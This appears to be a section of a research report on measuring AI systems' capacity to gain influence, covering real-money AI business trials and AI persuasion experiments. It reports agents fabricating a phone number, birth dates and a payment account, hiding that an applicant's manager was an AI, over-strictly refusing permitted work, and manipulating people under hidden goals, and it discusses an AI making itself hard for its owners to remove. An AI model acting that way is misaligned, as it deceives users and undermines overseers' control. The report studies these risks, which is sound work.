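Skill at tasks with checkable answers also doesn't carry over reliably to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A client's loyalty after a year is both hard to define and slow to confirm. The article also cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal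 data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimated that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

Working time is also a poor guide to how long a relationship lasts. If a small shop's books take two hours a month, three years of bookkeeping take only 72 hours, but the shopkeeper has 36 chances to leave. Even occasional mistakes by the AI may make her do so. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the AI had a 98% chance of getting each month's books right, independent of the other months, it would have a 48% chance of getting through three years without an error.

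The time horizon is more useful for showing how quickly a long trial goes out of date. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about 12, although the newer model's estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Old models can also become unavailable, which is partly why METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January.

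By the time a year-long trial ends, few people may still use the model it tested. If that model built a profitable business, its successors probably can too, but if it failed, the assessor has learned little about them. She could upgrade the model during the trial, as a real owner would, since a business keeps its customers and bank account when it changes its software. That would fairly test what an AI-run business can achieve over time, but it would not show a developer whether a particular model is safe to release.

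### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Time also gives people a chance to copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured the effect of this copying in an experiment known as Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

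Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the social condition into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and people saw only the counts from their own. Since the worlds also had the same songs and similar people, any large differences between them had to come from chance and from people influencing one another.

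The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the social condition also showed download counts beside them. The second time, the social condition listed the songs from most to least popular, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

They measured how unequal and how unpredictable the songs' success was. For inequality, they used the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average gap in market share between two songs. It runs from 0, when all songs are equally popular, to almost 1, when one song gets every download. For unpredictability, they used the average gap in the same song's market share between two worlds, across all 28 possible pairs. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and measured the gap between the halves.

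In both runs, success was spread more unequally among songs in all eight social worlds than in the independent one, and a song's success varied more between social worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine, mentions a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. He attributes such differences to cumulative advantage, in which a song gets a few early downloads, more or less by chance, and these attract more.

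Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. Better songs still did better on average in the social worlds. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

A trial in which one AI seller tries to build a reputation is like one of these worlds. Suppose two identical AI bookkeepers work in similar towns. In the first, an early client happens to own a busy café and praises the service to everyone she meets. In the second, the early clients are just as satisfied but keep to themselves. An assessor who watched only the first town would conclude that the AI is good at winning a following, but would conclude the opposite from watching only the second. Kapoor and colleagues accept a similar limit on trials in real settings, because when there are only a few runs, the variation between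 them can be larger than the difference between two agents. They recommend such trials for finding out what an agent can do, but advise against using them to rank agents.

Music Lab does not show how large this effect would be for a business. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part and people can share opinions. But quality may matter more for bookkeepers than it did for songs, because music is a matter of taste, while a client can eventually check whether her bookkeeper got the tax return right.

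An AI could also try to fake its own early success. In a related experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the songs' real order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A test in which each customer decides alone would miss this route to influence.

### One seller and ten thousand

Running the trial in eight towns instead of one would show how much the results vary, provided the towns stay separate. Salganik and colleagues could keep their worlds separate because they controlled what each participant saw. Real towns share newspapers, review sites and banks, so a complaint in one town can make the AI lose a client in another. Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one subject of an experiment changes the result for another.

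Interference matters most when many copies of an AI do the same thing. In a city where 1,000 small shops each pay $100 a month for bookkeeping, a single AI that charges $80 might win 50 of them and take in $4,000 a month. Ten thousand copies could not all do this, because there would be ten copies for every shop, and they would undercut one another until the price was close to the cost of running them. An assessor who tried one copy in each of a hundred cities could find that it made money in every one and still be wrong about what would happen if all the copies worked in the same city.

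Testing copies of an AI separately can also underestimate their combined influence. The copies might recommend one another, tell one another which banks ask the fewest questions, or agree on prices, as the AI agents in Vending-Bench Arena did. A test of a single seller would not have shown that agreement.

Economists have met this problem in field experiments on public policy. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young, educated jobseekers. They varied the share of jobseekers offered help, from none in some areas to all in others. Those offered help were more likely to find stable work than those who were not, but part of their gain came at the expense of other jobseekers nearby, especially where jobs were scarce. A simple comparison of the two groups would have overstated how many jobs a national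 programme could add.

An AI gains influence when it takes income from human bookkeepers, but not when its copies take clients from one another, because their combined income does not grow. A trial with a single seller leaves out this competition between copies, so it overstates what they would earn together.

### Counterparties who notice

A programme can also stop working because it grows large enough to attract opposition. In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, Bold and colleagues (2018) compared two versions of a scheme to hire extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. Pupils' test scores rose when an international charity ran the scheme, but not when the government ran it with identical contracts. The researchers attribute much of the difference to bureaucratic and political opposition, which delayed the government's version and changed how people understood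 the contracts.

An AI that does well in a small trial may face new restrictions once many agents do the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in very large numbers. App Store reviews already seem to have slowed, possibly because more developers use coding agents, and they think Apple may have to change its policies. One app from one agent gave Apple little reason to do so. If thousands follow, Apple could charge for each submission, require proof that a person is responsible, or limit how many apps an account can submit.

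Counterparties could also become more welcoming. A bank that has lent profitably to a few AI-run companies might start to advertise for more. In either case, an assessor who repeats a trial a year later faces a changed counterparty, and she may have helped to change it if she published the first result. Kapoor and colleagues add that the AI's position changes too, because more information about the task will be on the internet by then. If the score differs in the second year, the assessor can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was a better model, a stricter reviewer or a helpful web page.

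### When short trials are enough

Much influence may still come from brief, largely unrelated dealings. A person who buys a phone case online has often never heard of the seller, doesn't come back and tells nobody about it. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a long task, because the problems don't depend on one another. An AI that earns its money from one-hour jobs for strangers is in much the same position, and an assessor can measure its abilities by sampling those jobs.

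For example, if the AI makes offers to 200 randomly chosen customers and 24 of them buy, at a profit of $5 each, an evaluator can expect 10,000 offers to produce about 1,200 sales and $6,000. This estimate is reasonable as long as the 10,000 customers resemble the first 200, do not hear about one another's purchases, and are not getting the same offer from many other AIs.

More time does not always bring more influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot changed people's political views much less than a single open conversation did. In Music Lab, better songs were more successful on average, so separate trials of quality have some value even where people copy one another. An AI whose work is clearly better than its rivals' would probably not fail badly once its customers began talking to one another, although nobody could predict how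 successful it would become.

An assessor could estimate compound growth without waiting three years. She could follow a few hundred customers for two months, measure how many stay and how many new customers each one brings in, and project growth from those rates. This is much better than extrapolating from three days of revenue, but it assumes that the rates will be similar in the thirtieth month to those in the second. That assumption is least plausible for an AI that is succeeding, since by then it may have run out of easy customers, attracted imitators or come to a regulator's attention.

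Short, separate trials work best for measuring an AI's ability to earn money from strangers. They are much less suited to measuring its ability to get bank loans, long contracts and loyal supporters, because these depend on its track record and on who else trusts it.

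## What happens when AI systems run businesses with real money?

Since early 2025, Andon Labs and its partners have put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop, a café and 15 small online businesses, with real money and customers. The vending machines lost money at first and later mostly made money, but their customers were largely the staff of AI companies. The businesses that sold to the general public have all lost money so far. People also arranged every agent's starting money and facilities, and most agents relied on people for much of the work.

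### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first trial ran for about a month in early 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It was given a starting balance, told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

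The customers were real, but the supply side was partly staged. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. It also acted as the wholesaler without telling the AI, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

The shop lost money. Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a night and a morning, it was also apparently convinced that it was a person, and it promised to deliver orders wearing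 a blue blazer.

Many of these losses came from conversations with customers, which the first Vending-Bench did not include. Its simulated customers bought according to a formula, while Anthropic's customers could keep asking for a lower price. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too quick to agree, and expected better tools and instructions to fix many of the mistakes.

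Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also gave it a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius still had to check with a person before buying anything. Two other agents joined it, one to make branded merchandise and another, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

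Loss-making weeks became rare, although Anthropic said the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The sums were small. In one message, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, put revenue so far at $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000. Seymour Cash may not have helped much. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gives more credit for the improvement to a rule that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

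The cause of the improvement is hard to identify because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and number of sites during the same period. The staff who bought from Claudius had also begun to lose interest after months of trying to trick it.

Some of the remaining mistakes would matter to an AI that wanted institutional influence. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a colleague told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted his way, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff called Mihir was the actual chief executive.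 The organisers had to take back control. A business that gives away its top job because of an unsupported claim would soon lose any influence it gained, though newer models may be harder to fool.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run the same test in their newsroom, with both the old and the new set-up. The reporters tried hard to break it, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked the AI into giving away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that the free items included a PlayStation 5. Ordinary customers don't usually work together to ruin a shop, so the result is a poor guide to everyday trade. It is more relevant to an AI with real influence, which would probably have enemies.

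Andon Labs kept expanding the project, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines at AI companies and related firms. In June 2026 Petersson, a co-founder of the company, told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic was now doing so well that he didn't think people could do much better. He was judging a system he had built, and the shop's customers work for the company that makes the AI.

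### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 and has to attract customers from the street. Andon Labs took a three-year lease on the shop, gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and picked the staff. Luna runs the shop using security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card.

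Accounts of how the shop is doing differ mostly because they describe different months. In the shop's first two weeks, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and Luna had already made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name after 13 days, cheerfully described growing revenue, a book club and deals to sell local artists' work. Stan reported that by August the shop had made sales but no profit.

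In September an SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, visited the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Screens there showed that Luna had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Its balance had fallen by $40,000 in five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate the original $100,000 would last about a year in total, a third of the lease, although some of the early spending was a one-time cost of opening the shop.

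By December, Andon Labs had moved Luna to Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the new model's name on the shop's tablet beside an unlabeled figure, $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop lost money faster in the autumn than before, but it could instead be the shop's total sales.

Luna has less control over the shop than many headlines suggest. In August several outlets reported that it had fired an employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan, Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and for months it gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said that a human boss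 would probably have acted much sooner.

Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores instructions from Luna, the AI manager, such as when following them would leave the sales floor empty. He also called Luna a decent manager that is flexible about time off. His account is useful evidence because an AI that depends on employees has only as much control as they allow it.

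daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that the truth would put them off. The number of applicants therefore doesn't show how many people would knowingly apply to work for an AI manager.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) says that Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. The article describes the café's first two weeks very favourably.

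Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a second-hand summary of Andon Labs' work, reports that the café lost $6,000 while Mona ran on Google's Gemini, before a GPT model from OpenAI took over. This doesn't contradict the early report, since a café can be full for its first fortnight and still lose money. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so the loss alone doesn't show that Mona did worse than a person would have.

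Publicity makes early sales in both cities unreliable evidence. Some people visit the first AI-run shop in town because an AI runs it, and the next AI to open one will not have that advantage. Novelty brings people in only once, according to Luna's post.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, the agents also had to think of a business. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses opened on 30 November. Each had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create other agents to help.

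The agents had to follow four rules. They could not contact strangers uninvited (cold outreach), and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

The ban on cold outreach protects the public from spam. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents sent 2,797 spam emails in 72 hours and earned nothing. But the ban also rules out one of the main ways a new firm finds its first clients, such as a new bookkeeper writing to every shop in the street. Agents under the ban had to wait for customers to come to them, and all 12 sales in the trial came through Google advertisements.

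None of the businesses made a profit. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports the losses for individual businesses, and Faisal reports the revenue figures.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

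Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least. Its advertising cost just $65 per business. It would not agree to the terms of service of websites that the businesses needed, and it interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away willing buyers. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

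Astra was right about the scoring, though, because an agent that left its $1,000 untouched for 77 hours would have beaten all 15 businesses. A test scored this way can't distinguish an agent that is unable to sell from one that chooses not to try, so assessors learn very little from it about what Astra could earn.

Claude Fable 5.2's results give a better idea of what current models can do. Its sales included reports that builders need for energy permits, which brought in $316, and same-day funeral programmes, which brought in $338. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses but also the largest loss, because Claude spent so much to find its two customers.

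Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 1.7%, Claude's eleven sales imply roughly 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,650 in revenue. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710, so the higher rate would have brought them close to breaking even. But 4% is a rule of thumb for established firms. Nobody gave a comparison group of people $1,000 each and 77 hours, and most of them might have lost money too.

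Gemini 4 Neon asked for the least help. It completed steps the others passed to a person, but it twice typed invented birth dates into sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date. The agents' honesty therefore affected how far they got without a human, which a ranking by profit does not show. Faisal says the rules allowed no human help, yet reports that Astra filed 21 requests for it, so people seem to have been available for at least some tasks.

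Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models. Randomly reassigning the ten results for Astra and Claude between the two models would produce a gap in average loss at least as large as the real one about a quarter of the time. The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. An AI that had to pay that cost would have lost more.

### Why the simulated scores don't transfer

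GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' simulated vending test with about $15,500, while GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing to real people. The move from simulation to reality may not fully explain this contrast, because several other things changed at the same time.

The two tests used different model versions and ran for different lengths of time. The September table of simulation results includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, while the December trial used GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The simulation covers a year, and the trial lasted 77 hours. A vending agent has to buy stock before it can sell any, so it too might be below its starting balance after 77 hours.

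The tasks have little in common beyond the aim of making money. In Vending-Bench 2, a formula guarantees some demand for a sensibly priced drink. The agents in the December trial had to invent a product that nobody had asked for and pay to promote it.

Doing nothing was free in the December trial, but in Vending-Bench 2 the location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days and go bankrupt soon afterwards. The same cautious agent could therefore look active in Vending-Bench 2 and idle in the December trial.

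A fair comparison would give one version of a model the same business twice, once simulated and once real, and track both balances daily. Project Vend came fairly close, because Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business. Even there, the best-known simulated results were for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the real one. Together, the trials suggest that a high simulated score does not guarantee a profit from real customers, but they can't show how much of the difference between simulated and real results comes from the simulation.

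### An app in the App Store

The App Store trial by Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get a product through an institution's approval process, and the agent succeeded. The trial, which did not aim to make money, was the first in a series the researchers call CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations).

The researchers chose a simple app because they were more interested in Apple's certificates, forms and review than in programming. The agent had its own computer, a Gmail account, an account for storing code and an Apple developer account. Setting this up took people about eight hours. The researchers also held two rehearsals, but didn't submit the app in either, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

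People stepped in five times during the trial. The researchers consider four of these unavoidable, because either Apple's rules required a person, as with a security check at login, or the supporting software crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it lost track of where it had stored its Apple login details and asked for help. It then found another way in by itself. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest of the trial's budget was spent waiting for Apple.

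The agent succeeded, but its logs, the records of what it did, also showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. Nobody noticed until later. The researchers had told the agent that it was being tested and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They think this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

The researchers told the agent about the test partly because a capable agent would probably have guessed anyway. They also argue that this awareness is mainly a problem for tests of how a system chooses to behave. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. The argument is sound for capability, but the phone number shows how the same instructions can distort evidence about what an agent chooses to do.

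Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its advertising screenshot had visible formatting errors. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that approval is a rough guide to quality. For assessing institutional influence, the approval itself is the important result, because an AI can get an institution's permission without deserving it. The trial produced real evidence that no simulated reviewer could have supplied, but it covers only one decision about a harmless app, and Apple still required a person to set up the developer account and release the app.

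### What makes a test open-world?

Kapoor and colleagues call tests of this kind open-world evaluations. They define them loosely, by how a test compares with an ordinary benchmark in five respects:

- Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sandbox.
- Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks and involves many steps that depend on one another.
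- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough for researchers to study each one closely.
- Human intervention: whether people may help with obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- Method of evaluation: whether researchers rely mainly on a close reading of the logs instead of a single score.

No single feature determines which projects Kapoor and colleagues count. They include one in which Claude played a Pokémon game, although it ran in a sandbox, because it was a single long task that people watched closely. They exclude some work in real settings, such as Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, because the purpose was to fix the flaws, not to measure the agents.

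Project Vend fits the description of an open-world evaluation well. *Make Me a Million-Bench* fits it only in part, because it has real customers but uses a short trial and ranks AI systems by average profit. Open-world evaluations are worst at producing this kind of ranking.

The researchers acknowledge that a small number of runs makes rankings unreliable and gives little information about how often an agent would succeed. A single success could come from an agent with only a one-in-five chance of getting an app published. More runs would help, but each costs about $1,000 and takes up a reviewer's time.

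When people help an AI run a business, it is hard to tell how much of the result to credit to the AI. In Project Vend, people delivered goods, approved purchases and rescued the AI from bad deals, so its later profits were partly due to them. Kapoor and colleagues still want to allow such help, because an agent that fails a test designed to keep out bots might be able to complete every step after it. They recommend recording each intervention and the reason for it. Assessors still have to decide which obstacles are irrelevant to what they are testing. A login check that only a person can pass is a nuisance for an app builder, but it is part of the test if the question is whether an AI can get access to institutions by itself.

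The real world also changes during and between trials. Nobody can rerun Andon Market's first spring with a better model, because the neighbourhood now knows about the shop. Long trials can also produce hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so researchers can miss important behaviour even when they search with software.

Finally, the people who run these trials usually write the only full account of them. Andon Labs designs its tests, runs them and reports the results. It has also begun to offer Pion, the software that ran the 15 businesses, to other companies. The losses it reports are more believable because they don't make its product look good. Reporters who visited Andon Market could check some of the company's claims, but nobody outside the company could check most of the online businesses' decisions.

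### Money earned and money entrusted

The trials give a fairly consistent picture of how well AI agents earned money in 2026. They could choose a product, build a website, set up advertising, order stock and serve customers with little help. They could also make a modest profit from a small group of people friendly to the project, but had not made one from the public. Two of the obstacles may shrink quickly, since models are getting cheaper to run and newer ones make fewer of Claudius's mistakes. Andon Labs concludes that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

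Profit is an incomplete measure of influence, however. Luna has not made a profit, yet it commissioned a mural, chose employees and made deals with local artists, using $100,000 that Andon Labs gave it. Many human leaders of charities, political parties and loss-making start-ups also have influence through money they did not earn. An AI could gain more by persuading people to put it in charge of their money than by selling funeral programmes. None of these trials tested that ability, since Andon Labs funded Luna as an experiment, not because Luna had won its trust.

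The agents also had no chance to turn money into lasting power. They were supposed to spend it on the business, and nobody checked whether a successful agent would try to buy political favours or pay people to protect its position. Nobody measured whether the artists and employees who dealt with Luna would side with it in a dispute.

Above all, the agents never had to keep control against their owners' wishes. Anthropic's organisers took the chief executive's job back from Mihir as soon as they wanted to, and Andon Labs replaced the models behind Luna and Mona. An AI has much more power if its owners can't easily remove it, perhaps because its customers, lenders and staff would object. An assessor could test for that only by letting an AI make itself hard to remove, which would expose the people who depended on the business to some of the risk.

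## Do persuasion experiments show whether an AI could win allies?

Persuasion experiments show that AI systems can change strangers' opinions and get small favours from them, often more effectively than skilled people can. They do not yet show that an AI could win allies. An ally keeps acting for another and makes some sacrifice to do so, but most experiments measure what people think or do within minutes of a single conversation. The clearest case of people taking an AI's side happened outside the laboratory, when ChatGPT users campaigned for months to save a model that OpenAI was withdrawing.

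### From an opinion to an alliance

Suppose an AI bookkeeper wants support from a shopkeeper who uses its service. It could get four different things from her:

- **A changed opinion.** She comes to believe that AI-run firms should be able to open bank accounts.
- **A one-off act.** She signs a petition saying so.
- **Repeated help.** She recommends the service to other shops month after month, and acts as a reference when it applies for a loan.
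- **Help under pressure.** She goes on vouching for the service after her own bank warns her about it.

Opinions and signatures can sway a local council if there are enough of them. But an AI that needs a reference every year, or customers who will object when its owner tries to replace it, needs people who will help it repeatedly and under pressure.

An assessor can measure someone's opinion in fifteen minutes but needs months to observe their loyalty. Measuring opinions is a poor substitute for observing loyalty, because opinions do not reliably predict even whether someone will sign a petition.

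### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

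The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The human experts had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During later coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little after coaching that the change could have been due to chance.

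The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted success very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

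This result offers little reassurance about online chats, where an AI has no need to slow down. It does suggest that the advantage could shrink where the AI doesn't set the pace, as in a meeting with a loan officer, though the researchers tested only text.

Most of the change in opinion also faded. When 2,782 participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Any measurable effect so long after one short chat is impressive, but an AI could not rely much on supporters whose conviction mostly disappears within a year.

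AI may also be better at making opponents doubt their views than at making supporters more confident. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that the AI made people more confident when it tried to.

### Petitions and donations

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, which may not have suited them.

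About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. This is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring repeated help. But nobody had talked to the participants in the meantime, so the result shows only that one conversation had no detectable lasting effect, and an AI that kept in touch might do better.

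Several of the same researchers had already tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

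The AI did less well when helping was tedious. Participants in the first experiment could raise extra money for the group behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI about the petition clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

Success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two was 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the second experiment also suggests that what changes opinions may not get signatures. Of eight persuasion strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

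Most of the people who changed their opinion did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. An AI looking for allies might therefore do better to mobilise people who already agree with it than to convert sceptics. An assessor who measures only how well an AI converts sceptics would miss its ability to mobilise supporters.

### When manipulation doesn't pay

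In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also asked people to part with money, and they counted the AI's manipulative tactics. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment fund. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another, they told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

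Afterwards, participants could commit some or all of a small bonus. In the policy studies, they could donate it to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra bonus on the investment plan they had just made, and in health they could exchange part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned this at the end. The table shows the share who committed money.

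| Subject | Cards, no AI | AI with a hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Finance | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The difference between AI and cards was statistically significant only in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. With the manipulative AI, 713 people invested their bonus and 431 did not, which is odds of 1.65. The odds with the cards were 1.09, so the odds ratio was 1.52. Opinions changed more than spending did. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the manipulative AI's goal, 65% switched, compared with 35% of people who read cards opposing their choice.

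Even the finance result doesn't show that the adviser won allies. These participants staked money on their own plan because they hoped to profit, so they trusted an investment but sacrificed nothing for the adviser.

The researchers used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false promises and appeals to fear or guilt. This check found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the AI with only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions raised money from almost exactly the same share of people, and they did not differ significantly in changing opinions or getting petitions signed.

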